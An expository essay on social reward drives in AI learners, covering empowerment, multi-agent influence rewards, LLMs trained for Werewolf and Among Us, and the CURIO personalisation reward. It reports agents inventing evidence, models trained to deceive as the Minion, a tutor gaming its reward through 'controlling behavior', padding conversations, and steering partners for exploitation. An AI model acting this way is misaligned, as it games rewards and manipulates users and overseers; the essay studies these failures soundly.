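Byrnes also thinks that a learner doesn't need a separate drive for empowerment, because a curious learner that can plan will learn that influence is useful for nearly anything it wants, and so will seek it. The two also partly agree on how complex the human reward is. When Byrnes suggested that a full description of it would take thousands of lines of code, Cannell said that this sounded reasonable. But Byrnes guesses that social instincts consist of about 30 separate reactions, and he thinks Cannell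 expects about five.

An interest sustained by control also has a limit. SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) summarises a talk in which the researcher David Abel paired empowerment with plasticity, roughly how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. Abel proved that no agent can maximise both. A learner that maximised its control over other people could not also be as open as possible to being changed by them.

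### What makes a learner care

Neither Byrnes nor Cannell expects curiosity or empowerment to produce kindness. In *Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes treats curiosity as a drive that intelligence may require, but kindness to friends as one that it doesn't. Cannell writes that an agent seeking only its own empowerment "does not love or hate us, but simply does not care". Such an agent would still study people to control them.

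Cannell would make an agent care about other people by having it maximise their empowerment. He cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which a simulated helper opened a door for another agent without any information about that agent's goal. When the helper planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a narrow tunnel that led to the reward, because the tunnel would limit that agent's options.

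Byrnes sees a similar problem in the long run. People want power and money partly so they can use them for fun, beauty and friendship, but an agent that valued only people's options would prefer that they never used them. It might even try to change what people want. Cannell suggests having the agent maximise people's options as of a fixed date, such as 2048, so that it has no stake in what they do with them afterwards. He would also have it learn what people want in the short term. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would remove this particular problem.

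Byrnes looks to the brain for a model of caring, and he discusses a difficulty he finds there in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid, and it hurts. You learned your concepts of Rita and politics, so your genes can't specify a connection from them to an inborn reaction. Byrnes has to explain how the reaction becomes connected to the right thought.

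Byrnes thinks the answer starts with your own feelings. Over your life, part of your brain learns to predict them, so the thought of being punched in the stomach makes you cringe. The thought of someone else being punched shares some of the same concepts, so it makes you cringe too, but less. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. When one of the crude detectors of other people fires, it also briefly turns your attention away from your own body and towards the other person, so any feeling your brain predicts at that moment is probably theirs. An inborn circuit can then react to the feeling without any concept of Rita.

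*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues for a simpler view, in which empathy arises by itself when a brain learns to predict its own rewards. But further learning should also remove that empathy. Watching someone else get punched in the stomach doesn't hurt yours, so a good predictor would gradually stop predicting pain, and you would stop cringing. Byrnes avoids this problem by supposing that the predictor learns only while you are attending to your own body.

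The inborn circuit's reaction depends on how you regard the other person. Byrnes describes the circuit with diagrams, but a simplified version is

r = f × s × p,

where p is how pleased or unhappy the other person seems, s is how much is at stake for you in dealing with them, and f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. Suppose you see that a colleague is miserable (p = −0.6) and that s is 0.5. If the colleague is a friend, your reward is −0.3, and you have a reason to help. If the colleague is an enemy, it is +0.3, which is schadenfreude. If f is zero, you feel nothing. In all three cases you have understood the colleague's feelings equally well. Learning to read people more accurately would make you a better friend and a more effective bully. Byrnes describes caring as a spectrum that runs from compassion through callous indifference to a wish to pick a fight.

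Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. It fires most often when someone is looking at or talking to you, and is therefore probably thinking about you. If that person is a friend and seems pleased, you get a reward for having pleased them. A learner with this circuit would therefore want both approval and the other person's good, and could pursue one more than the other depending on when the circuit usually fired.

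All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes says he is less confident in the more specific parts of the account, and that these particular circuits are speculative. Nobody has found the neurons that would carry out the calculation.

### Revisions and objections since 2025

Byrnes first described the compassion and spite circuit in 2024. In November 2025 he developed it in two posts, *Social drives 1*, on a reward for sympathy, and *Social drives 2*, on a reward for approval. He had called the detectors' effect on attention a "flag" for thinking about another member of one's species, but in April 2026 he renamed it the social attention reflex, by analogy with the way people turn towards a sudden noise. The new name fits the idea that inborn detectors trigger attention to people but don't sustain it, since a reflex is brief.

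In a comment on *Social drives 1*, one reader objected that a single scale from friend to enemy is too simple. People can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still wanting that soldier's side to lose, the reader noted. They can admire a competitor they dislike, and a close friend's success can hurt more than a stranger's if it is in something they care about themselves. The formula gets each of these cases wrong if f has one fixed value per person. Letting f change from moment to moment would fix that, but unless the theory also explained what changes f, it could fit any reaction.

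A commenter on *Social drives 2* argues that a desire for approval can keep people enforcing a social rule once others already do, but that some other motive must have started the enforcement. Someone replying in the thread accepts much of this and suggests that such customs begin for reasons that aren't social. Attention to people could also start for a reason that isn't social and continue for one that is. An infant might first look at a face because of three dark blobs, and keep looking years later because the person matters to it.

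Compassion can also turn people's attention away from someone who is suffering. If a friend's misery is unpleasant to think about, the easiest remedy is to think about something else. Byrnes accepts that this happens, as when people who work with trauma victims burn out and leave. He finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. The social attention reflex may be part of the reason people do, because it is involuntary. A machine rewarded for other people's happiness, but with nothing to keep its attention on them, could learn to avoid anyone who was unhappy.

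## Game-playing agents rewarded for understanding or influencing each other

Researchers have built social drives into groups of agents that learn in the same game, mostly to get them to cooperate. Ordinary rewards often fail to make agents pay attention to each other. Ndousse and Levine (2021) found in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that in most circumstances standard agents do not pick up useful behaviour from experts around them. The designs below instead reward agents directly for meeting others, changing what others do or predicting what others believe.

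### A reward for keeping a partner in view

*Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that an agent can't learn to predict a partner it rarely sees. Giving agents a network for predicting their partner did not make them meet it more often. An agent rewarded only for accurate predictions might even move to an empty part of the world, where nothing happens and its predictions are correct.

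The researchers took their solution from the experiment in which people who had been deprived of control asked more revealing questions about a stranger. Their agent's reward is

r = r_task + α · exp(Kc),

where c counts how often the partner has recently been in view and K is a constant. The weight α changes during training:

α = ½(1 + tanh(−15Δ)) − 0.1 ln p.

Here Δ is the recent change in the agent's lowest scores, and p is the probability the agent gave to the action its partner took. The agent therefore has more reason to seek out its partner when its scores fall or its predictions are poor.

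With these settings, the quality of an agent's predictions has little effect on its reward. When scores are steady, the first term is 0.5. Giving the partner's action a probability of 30 per cent adds 0.12 to this, and predicting it perfectly adds nothing. So an agent with nothing left to learn about its partner still gets about four fifths as much reward for staying near it as the less accurate agent does, which makes the drive closer to a desire for company than to curiosity.

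Nguyen and colleagues tested the reward in a game with two agents and three coloured landmarks. Each agent has to reach the landmark of its own colour but can't see what that colour is, so it depends on a message from its partner. The team's score is the negative of the two agents' average distance from their goals. Only one agent learned, and its partners came from a pool of ten that the researchers had trained beforehand.

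| Learner | Team score | Error in predicting partner (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| No model of partner | −17.72 | – |
| No model, rewarded for meeting | −17.66 | – |
| Model of partner only | −17.39 | 1.22 |
| Model, rewarded for novelty | −17.26 | 1.16 |
| Model, rewarded for surprise | −17.26 | 1.21 |
| Model, rewarded for influence | −17.18 | 1.12 |
| Model, rewarded for meeting (fixed α) | −16.82 | 0.84 |
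| Model, rewarded for meeting (changing α) | −16.64 | 0.86 |

The fall in error from 1.22 to 0.86 means the typical probability the learner gave to its partner's actual move rose from about 29 to 42 per cent. The team score improved by only about 4 per cent, but most of the gain came from the partner getting closer to its goal. The learner had apparently found out which messages its partner would understand.

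The reward for meeting barely helped a learner without a model of its partner. General curiosity helped much less than the reward for meeting, but the two worked well together, and adding novelty to the fixed-weight version reduced the error to 0.76. This fits the second hypothesis about people, in which a bias brings a learner into contact with others and the rest comes from general learning.

In a second game, two agents collected apples, some of which were too heavy for one agent alone. The partners ranged from selfish to altruistic. For agents with selfish partners, the reward for meeting helped most when few apples were heavy, because an agent that recognised a selfish partner early could take more apples for itself. When every apple was heavy, recognising a selfish partner helped little, since the partner would not cooperate anyway. When the partner was altruistic, its score rose too.

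### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influence. After each action, agent k works out how every other agent j would have behaved if k had acted differently. Its influence reward is

c = Σⱼ D_KL[p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s)],

which it adds to the game's own reward. The first probability describes j's next action given what k did. The second is an average over everything k might have done, weighted by how likely k was to do it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and s is j's situation. If j would have acted the same way whatever k did, the reward is zero. On average, the reward equals the information that k's actions carry about j's, which makes it a social form of empowerment.

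The researchers tested groups of five agents in two games where selfish behaviour hurts everyone. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and whoever is cleaning can't pick apples. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly. The table gives each group's total reward. The inequality-averse agents come from an earlier study and lose reward when their earnings differ too much from the group's.

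| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No social reward | 89 | 485 |
| Averse to inequality | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from own model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat having no social reward, but none beat inequality aversion in both games. However, inequality-averse agents have to see one another's rewards, and the influence agents didn't. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found in a search. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined curiosity with empowerment in the same two games and found no conclusive benefit. It used a different learning algorithm and no such search.

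In one run of Cleanup, an agent rewarded for influencing others moved only when it was going for an apple. Agents that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements whether there were any, and this gave it influence over them.

In the version with messages, listeners earned reward for their actions only from the game, so they had no reason to respond to a message unless it helped them. Agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues note that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, because a liar would then lose its influence. They also accept that an agent could influence others through its actions without cooperating. Shah and colleagues point out that the influence reward is the same whether or not anyone benefits.

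In the last version, each agent learned to predict what the others would do and used these predictions to estimate its own influence. Agents that learned to predict others but had no influence reward did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as agents that also had the reward.

Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *PIMAEX*, combining influence with curiosity to encourage groups of agents to explore. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) extends it differently, with agents that act on their own estimates of how others are doing, without seeing the others' rewards. These estimates were enough to start and sustain cooperation in versions of both games and in a third, Escape Room. Agents that could see the true rewards produced more in Harvest, but the extra went to a few of them. Jaques and colleagues had seen something similar in Cleanup, where some agents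 ended up with nothing when agents were rewarded for the whole group's earnings.

### A reward for predicting beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for knowing what others believe. Each agent has an explicit set of beliefs about the game. To guess what another agent believes, it starts from its own beliefs and adds a learned correction. Its reward is

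r = r_task − λ · (1/K) Σᵢ error(Bᵢ, bᵢ),

where Bᵢ is its guess, bᵢ is what agent i actually believes, K is the number of agents and λ sets the weight. An agent can therefore earn reward for correctly predicting that another agent is mistaken. This is a grounded reward, meaning that the agent must be right about the other and not merely confident. But the researchers could calculate it only because they could read every agent's beliefs during training, which nobody can do with a person.

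They tested it in a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two good agents get a clue about which landmark is the target and try to stay close to it, while an adversary has to work out the target by watching them.

| Agents rewarded for predicting others' beliefs | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

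The reward helped whichever side had it. Good agents given the reward sometimes swapped landmarks, and an adversary given it moved to a landmark more decisively. These results are preliminary and come from five runs per condition in one simple game.

Like the reward for familiarity in Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology, this one draws an agent to others it can already predict. An agent can also increase the reward by changing what others believe. Oguntola and colleagues intend this because they hope it will encourage communication, but an agent could also make others predictable in less helpful ways.

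### Making others predictable

Suppose a partner has to enter one of two rooms, and an agent can either signal to it or lock one of the doors. The table compares the best possible predictor's error with the agent's influence, both in bits.

| What the agent does | What the partner does | Prediction error | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Picks either room at random | 1 | 0 |
| Signals a room chosen at random | Follows the signal 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.53 |
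| Always locks the left door | Always goes right | 0 | 0 |
| Locks a door chosen at random | Always takes the other door | 0 | 1 |

Always locking the same door makes the partner perfectly predictable, but it earns no influence reward because the agent never gives the partner a different action to respond to. Locking a randomly chosen door gives the best possible result for both predictability and influence. A reward for influence therefore discourages some ways of constraining a partner, but not constraint in general.

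In a test by Jaques and colleagues, one agent was trapped in a box, and another could either let it out or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents rewarded for influence opened it in 88 per cent of runs. A freed agent can respond in more ways than a trapped one, so it offers more scope for influence. It is also harder to predict for that reason, so an agent rewarded only for accurate predictions might have left the box shut.

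Oguntola and colleagues' reward has a related problem. For beliefs about a set of options, such as which landmark is the target, they measure error by cross-entropy. If the other agent's belief is a probability, a perfect guess of that belief still has an error of 0.69 when the agent is undecided between two options, but only 0.33 when it is 90 per cent sure of one. An agent can therefore gain by making others more certain, even of something false.

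Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, deliberately rewarded agents for making a partner predictable. Their agent estimates the partner's strategy z in each round of a game, and its reward is

r = (1 − β) · r_task − β · d(zⱼ, zⱼ₋₁),

where d measures how much the strategy has changed since the previous round. In a driving game, a fast car that moved left early enough to pass led a slower car to keep right in the next round. The agent with this reward was the only one that learned to avoid all collisions. In another game, a speaker kept the same code only if the agent passed close by. The agent learned to make this detour, and it scored higher than an agent that was told the current code but didn't keep it stable. An agent rewarded only for stability (β = 1) also kept the code fixed, but ignored the task it was supposed to use the code for.

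The partners in these games followed rules that made it possible to stabilise them, but people may be much harder to stabilise. Stabilising a partner can be considerate, as when a driver signals early. However, *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) describes agents that steer a partner towards strategies the agents can exploit for higher rewards. In its example, a self-driving car gains a speeding driver's trust and then gradually slows the driver down near traffic or construction. This could make the road safer, but the same method would work if only the car benefited.

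### Individuals and shared habits

An agent can predict its partners well without knowing them as individuals if they all behave alike. Nguyen and colleagues' learner built a representation of its current partner from what it had seen, so it could in principle tell individuals apart, but it only needed to distinguish members of a small, fixed pool. In Jaques and colleagues' experiments, an agent could have based its predictions on individual quirks or on habits that the whole group shared, and the scores do not distinguish the two. Oguntola and colleagues' agents learned a separate correction for each of the others, but because the others had fixed roles, these corrections may have described adversaries in general rather than a particular one.

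More recent designs separate the two kinds of knowledge. In *ToMCAT* (2025), a network learns general expectations about many types of teammate, then revises them as it watches a particular teammate act. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) applies a related method to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Its network estimates how likely a partner is to have each of several intentions, such as picking up an onion. The designers chose the list of intentions, so the network cannot represent any others.

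### Language models that play hidden-role games

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to play a version of Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify an imposter who is killing them. As part of its training, the model learned to predict who the imposter was from what it had seen and heard. It also received a reward for each message,

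r = B(after) − B(before),

where B adds up the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the real imposter. Like the influence reward, this depends on changing others, but only changes towards the truth increase it.

The full method won twice as often as a model trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of the gain came from learning to predict the imposter, and the reward for messages added relatively little. The crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the real imposter, because the reward depended on whether a message led others to the right answer, not on whether it was true.

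In some early runs, all the crewmates learned to stay silent and vote out anyone who spoke, who was always the imposter. They won almost every game by behaving predictably, without having to understand anyone. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by including one crewmate that did not learn and so could not adopt the convention.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded understanding and influence separately in the hidden-role games Werewolf and Avalon. The first reward measured how accurately a model identified hidden roles, and the second measured whether other players then acted as it intended. Before any training, the researchers tried instructing models to work out the roles, plan their influence, or do both. One model's win rate in Werewolf fell from 21 to 12 per cent when they told it only to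 plan its influence, but rose to 34 per cent when they also told it to work out the roles. A model that persuades others before it knows whom to suspect can get the wrong player voted out. But the other four models won more often with the influence instructions alone than with neither set of instructions, one by 9 percentage points and the rest by 2 to 2.5, so the evidence for this danger comes from one model.

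Training with both rewards raised the win rate in nine-player Werewolf from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent. The trained team won between 72 and 96 per cent of its games against nine different models playing the werewolves. The agents were not rewarded for winning, but they could be rewarded for voting out a werewolf, which is most of what a team must do to win.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model only to identify the werewolves. On a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day of a game and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third day. The model had therefore learned to use evidence about the particular players in each game, as well as general habits. But the hidden roles lasted for only one game, so the model did not have to get to know anyone over time.

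Knowing what someone believes may not be enough to predict what they will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that language models can answer questions about a character's beliefs but struggle to predict the character's actions. It tests whether reinforcement learning can teach models to connect beliefs to actions. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) rewards social behaviour more broadly. Its language-model agents receive rewards based on human motives such as self-presentation and emotional support, and then form their own social ties. These motives are closer to wanting company or approval than to wanting to know about others.

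Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding influence alone could produce models that are persuasive but misleading. This happened in one of their own experiments, where they trained five models to play the Minion, a player who knows who the werewolf is and tries to protect it. They rewarded the models for getting other players to vote for someone else. All five improved, although two improved only slightly.

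## A language model rewarded for learning about its user

In the hidden-role games, a model learned about the other players in order to beat them, but an assistant can learn about its user in order to help, since the same answer doesn't suit everyone. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to find out what kind of person they were talking to and adapt within a single conversation. One of the researchers, Natasha Jaques, had earlier worked on game-playing agents that were rewarded for influencing each other. Their new method, CURIO, adds a reward for turns that improve an estimate of the user.

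Developers usually train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They use people's judgements to train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Wan and colleagues see two reasons why this produces impersonal assistants. The score usually arrives only at the end of a conversation, so it gives little indication of which early question led to better advice later. And if most users in the training data want the same thing, an assistant can score well by giving it to everyone, without learning what the others would have liked.

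### A hidden type and six rewards

In CURIO, each user has a type, u, such as a learning style or the exercise plan that suits them best. The type stays the same throughout the conversation. It affects how the user replies and how good a given answer is, but the assistant can't observe it. From the conversation alone, one can only form a belief, b, which gives each possible type a probability.

A separate language model, a classifier called the user model, supplies this belief. After each reply from the user, it reads the conversation so far and produces new probabilities. Depending on the task, the researchers either trained it beforehand or only prompted it, and they kept it frozen while the assistant learned. Another language model plays the user, and the reward model scores the whole conversation at the end.

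CURIO's curiosity is unusual because its classifier is frozen. Earlier curious learners earned reward when their world models improved. In CURIO, the assistant earns reward by drawing out evidence about the user, which improves the classifier's belief without changing its weights.

Wan and colleagues tried six ways of turning the belief into a reward. In the table, u* is the true type, b and b′ are the beliefs before and after a turn, and K is the number of types. The last three columns give an example with two types, in which the belief in the true type starts at 0.5 and either rises to 0.8 and stays there or falls to 0.1.

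| Reward | Formula | Rise to 0.8 | Each later turn at 0.8 | Fall to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | b′(u*) − b(u*) | 0.30 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Log-accuracy gain | ln b′(u*) − ln b(u*) | 0.47 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Accuracy level | b′(u*) − 1/K | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Entropy reduction | H(b) − H(b′) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Certainty level | ln K − H(b′) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Information gain | D_KL(b′ ‖ b) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.37 |

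The three accuracy rewards are grounded, because the program has to look up the user's true type to compute them. The other three are ungrounded, because they depend only on the classifier's confidence or on how much its estimate has changed.

Log-accuracy gain equals information gain on average when the classifier is well calibrated. Suppose the classifier is right in 80 per cent of the cases where it gives a type a probability of 0.8. The log-accuracy gain is then ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, in those cases and ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, in the rest. The average is 0.19, which is also the information gain. The two rewards differ on average only when the classifier's confidence is misplaced, and an assistant has many opportunities to cause this during training.

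### Longer conversations

The rewards for accuracy level and accuracy gain are equal on the turn when the classifier identifies the user's type. After that, the gain reward is zero, while the level reward stays at 0.3 per turn. The level reward totals 3.0 over ten turns and 6.0 over twenty, although the assistant has learned nothing since the first turn. An assistant given the level reward should therefore prolong conversations, and Wan and colleagues saw conversations grow longer.

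The gain reward therefore works like curiosity. The level reward works like a wish for company, as did the reward for keeping a partner in view in Nguyen and colleagues' game.

### Controlling behaviour

When the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's true type falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability of the wrong type rises to 0.9. All three ungrounded rewards give the assistant 0.37 for this change, almost twice what they give when the probability of the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The assistant can get the reward by making any type look certain, and it may find some types easier to fake or serve.

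Wan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a simulated teacher whose students preferred to learn either through stories or through hands-on activities. With the entropy-based rewards, the teacher did very well with one kind of student and badly with the other. In one case, a student asked for stories and the teacher insisted on a hands-on approach. The researchers call this "controlling behavior" and explain it as an attempt to get the classifier to identify the student as one particular type. The classifier's input includes what the teacher says, so a teacher that constantly talks about hands-on activities makes the student look more like a hands-on learner.

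A simple calculation shows why grounding helps. Suppose half the students prefer stories and half prefer activities, and the teacher always talks until the classifier is 95 per cent sure that the student prefers activities. A reward for entropy reduction gives the teacher 0.49 for every student. A reward for accuracy gain gives 0.45 for each student who prefers activities and −0.45 for each who prefers stories, so it averages zero. A reward for log-accuracy gain averages −0.83, a heavy penalty for this strategy.

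Even with grounding, an accuracy reward can favour exaggeration. Suppose a student's replies make activities 70 per cent likely. If the classifier reports 0.7, its expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the teacher gets it to report 0.99, the expected accuracy rises to 0.70, although nobody has learned anything more about the student. A logarithmic reward reverses the incentive because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. The expected value of ln b(u*) falls from −0.61 for a report of 0.7 to −1.39 for a report of 0.99. An accuracy reward can therefore push an assistant to settle on a type too early, and the logarithmic version discourages this.

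Ordinary training, without a curiosity reward, had a similar weakness. When the reward model had no information about what each student preferred, the teacher adopted a style called "role-playing video", which mixed the two styles and was neither of them, yet the reward model scored it highly. The assistant could therefore game its reward even without a bonus for learning about users, but an ungrounded bonus gave it another reward to game.

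### Results

Wan and colleagues first tested CURIO on a task in which the right recommendation depended only on the user's type. The assistant acted as a health adviser, questioned a simulated user over several turns and then recommended an exercise strategy. It earned the task's reward only if the strategy was the right one for the user's profile. Before reinforcement learning, the assistant succeeded 54 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 68.5 per cent, and the best version of CURIO reached 87.5 per cent.

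CURIO's advantage came partly from better performance with new users. The researchers suspect that ordinary training led the assistant to memorise which strategies went with which superficial details, whereas CURIO taught it to ask questions that distinguished one user from another. This explanation is plausible, but success rates alone can't confirm it.

The lessons were a harder test because the teacher had to teach the student as well as learn about them. The researchers had Gemini, Google's language model, compare conversations from two trained teachers and choose the better one, first on how well it suited the student's true preference and then on general quality. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons CURIO won against ordinary training, so 50 would be a tie. The figures vary between versions of the paper.

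| Reward | Personalisation | Quality | Personalisation (July 2025 revision) | Quality (July 2025 revision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | 75.25 | 40.25 | 57.28 | 28.16 |
| Log-accuracy gain | 74 | 57.5 | 75.95 | 54.43 |
| Accuracy level | – | – | 92.09 | 12.66 |

Of these rewards, only log-accuracy gain improved personalisation without lowering quality, and it did so in both versions. The accuracy gain beat ordinary training on personalisation but lost on quality, by margins that depend heavily on the version. The accuracy level won nine in ten comparisons on personalisation and lost almost as many on quality. A teacher that keeps demonstrating that it knows a student's learning style, or one that drags out the lesson, would produce this pattern.

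Wan and colleagues report that the log-accuracy version has significantly higher quality than ordinary training, but the evidence is stronger for one set of figures than for the other. The decimals in the table fit 400 comparisons for the first pair of columns and 316 for the second. With samples of that size, chance alone would move a result by about 2.5 to 3 percentage points, so 57.5 is clearly above a tie, but 54.43 may not be.

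All the students were simulated by language models, which may be far more forthcoming than a child who has never thought about learning styles. There were only two styles. The judge was also a language model, and it could have rated a conversation as more personalised because it mentioned the right style often. Most importantly, the researchers knew each student's true type because they had assigned it, and all the successful rewards depend on that knowledge. Oguntola and colleagues had the same advantage with their game-playing agents.

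### Rewards that cancel out

Adding a reward can change what a learner learns to do. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells the case of a simulated cyclist that earned extra reward on the way to its destination and learned to ride in circles to collect more. Similarly, if an assistant earned reward whenever the classifier's belief improved and lost none when it got worse, the assistant could repeatedly worsen and then improve that belief, collecting 0.3 each time.

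The remedy is to charge as much for going backwards as the learner earned for going forwards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out the general form. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Potential works like height on a hillside. The learner earns reward for climbing and pays it back for descending, so it can't profit from going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this "potential-based shaping" leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. (The exception is simply rescaling the original reward.)

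Three of CURIO's rewards have this form once the discount factor is included. Accuracy gain uses the potential b(u*), log-accuracy gain uses ln b(u*), and entropy reduction uses −H(b). The two level rewards and information gain don't have this form. The paper's website presents the shaping theorem as justifying the three that do, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these rewards may simply make a good policy easier to learn.

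The theorem they cite comes from Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, a two-page abstract from 2013. A POMDP is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden, as a user's type is. Eck and colleagues let the potential depend on the agent's belief instead of the true state. They say that proofs like the earlier ones would carry over, but they don't give one. In their test, a simulated robot had to check rocks of unknown quality, collect only the good ones and then leave. Leaving guaranteed 10 points, so a robot that planned only a few steps ahead tended to leave at once. With a potential that favoured being sure about the rocks before leaving, it stayed and earned more. An adviser that recommends running before asking about the user's knees makes the same mistake as the robot that left at once.

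### What happens on the last turn

A conversation ends, and this matters for the theorem. Over N turns, the discounted bonuses add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γᴺΦ(bₙ) − Φ(b₀),

where bₙ is the belief after the last turn. The potentials in between cancel, as the losses did in Kim and colleagues' ideal reward. The assistant can't do anything about Φ(b₀), the potential at the start. It can do a good deal about Φ(bₙ). As *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out, a learner that maximises the shaped total over a limited number of steps is therefore not maximising the original one.

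In a very long task the leftover term hardly matters, because γᴺ is close to zero. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) uses a limit of 324 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.95, less than a ten-millionth of the final potential would remain after that many steps. Wan and colleagues list the same discount factor but only ten turns, which leaves about 60 per cent of the final potential.

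They also list a weight of 9 for the bonus. With that weight, ending the conversation with the classifier's belief in the true type at 0.8 instead of 0.5 is worth 9 × 0.95 × 0.3, or about 2.6 points of a score paid on the last turn. That increase in belief could therefore make up for a reward model score up to 2.6 points lower. Whether 2.6 points is a lot depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, but the best policy is no longer guaranteed to be the original one.

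A known fix is to set the potential to zero when the episode ends. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, credit it to the computer scientist Marek Grześ. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why it works. On each step, the shaping reward subtracts the potential added on the step before. No later step can subtract the potential added on the last one, so that potential has to be zero.

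The next table compares the two arrangements for accuracy gain in a three-turn conversation without discounting. One assistant raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.8 on the first turn, and the other learns nothing.

| Assistant | Last turn | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the type | Final belief earns reward | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Learns nothing | Final belief earns reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
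| Learns the type | Final potential is zero | 0.3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Learns nothing | Final potential is zero | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the final potential is zero, both assistants receive the same total gain reward, so any difference in their overall reward must come from the task. The theorem therefore holds for CURIO's gain rewards if the last turn's reward cancels those from earlier turns, but not if it is calculated like the others.

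CURIO departs from the textbook case in two other ways, and neither is a problem. Its potential depends on the classifier's reading of the whole conversation and on a type hidden from the assistant. Forbes and colleagues prove that a potential can depend on anything, provided that what remains of the sum doesn't depend on the learner's actions. They also describe a way to convert almost any curiosity reward into this form, and in two small grid worlds this method kept agents from settling on a bad policy. Freezing the classifier also helps. The classical guarantee is for a potential that stays fixed, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), and a classifier that kept learning would change the potential during training.

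Because of discounting, once the belief has settled at 0.8, the shaped form of accuracy gain gives a reward of 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.8, or −0.04, for every further turn, which slightly discourages padding. Log-accuracy has a negative potential, so its shaped reward is positive, at about 0.01 per further turn. Both amounts are small compared with the level reward of 0.3 per turn.

A learner may also fail to find the best policy even when the bonuses are guaranteed not to change it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example in which a simulated agent must walk to a goal past pools of lava. Halfway there, stepping into the lava brings an immediate bonus of 0.5, because the episode ends and the potential jumps from a negative number to zero. The best step forward brings at most 0.12. The bonuses for a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or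 dies, but a learner has to discover this. Log-accuracy gain with a final potential of zero would create the same problem. Ending a conversation when the belief in the user's true type is 0.1 would bring a bonus of 2.3 on the last turn, compared with 0.22 when the belief is 0.8.

### A drive or a training aid

The last turn also affects what kind of curiosity this is. If the bonus cancels out, it is a training aid. It rewards a good question right away instead of at the end of the conversation, and it gives the assistant no reason to learn more about the user than the task makes worthwhile. If the final belief earns reward, the assistant has a drive in the ordinary sense. It will give up some success at the task to know its user better, much as the monkeys gave up juice to look at a high-ranking male.

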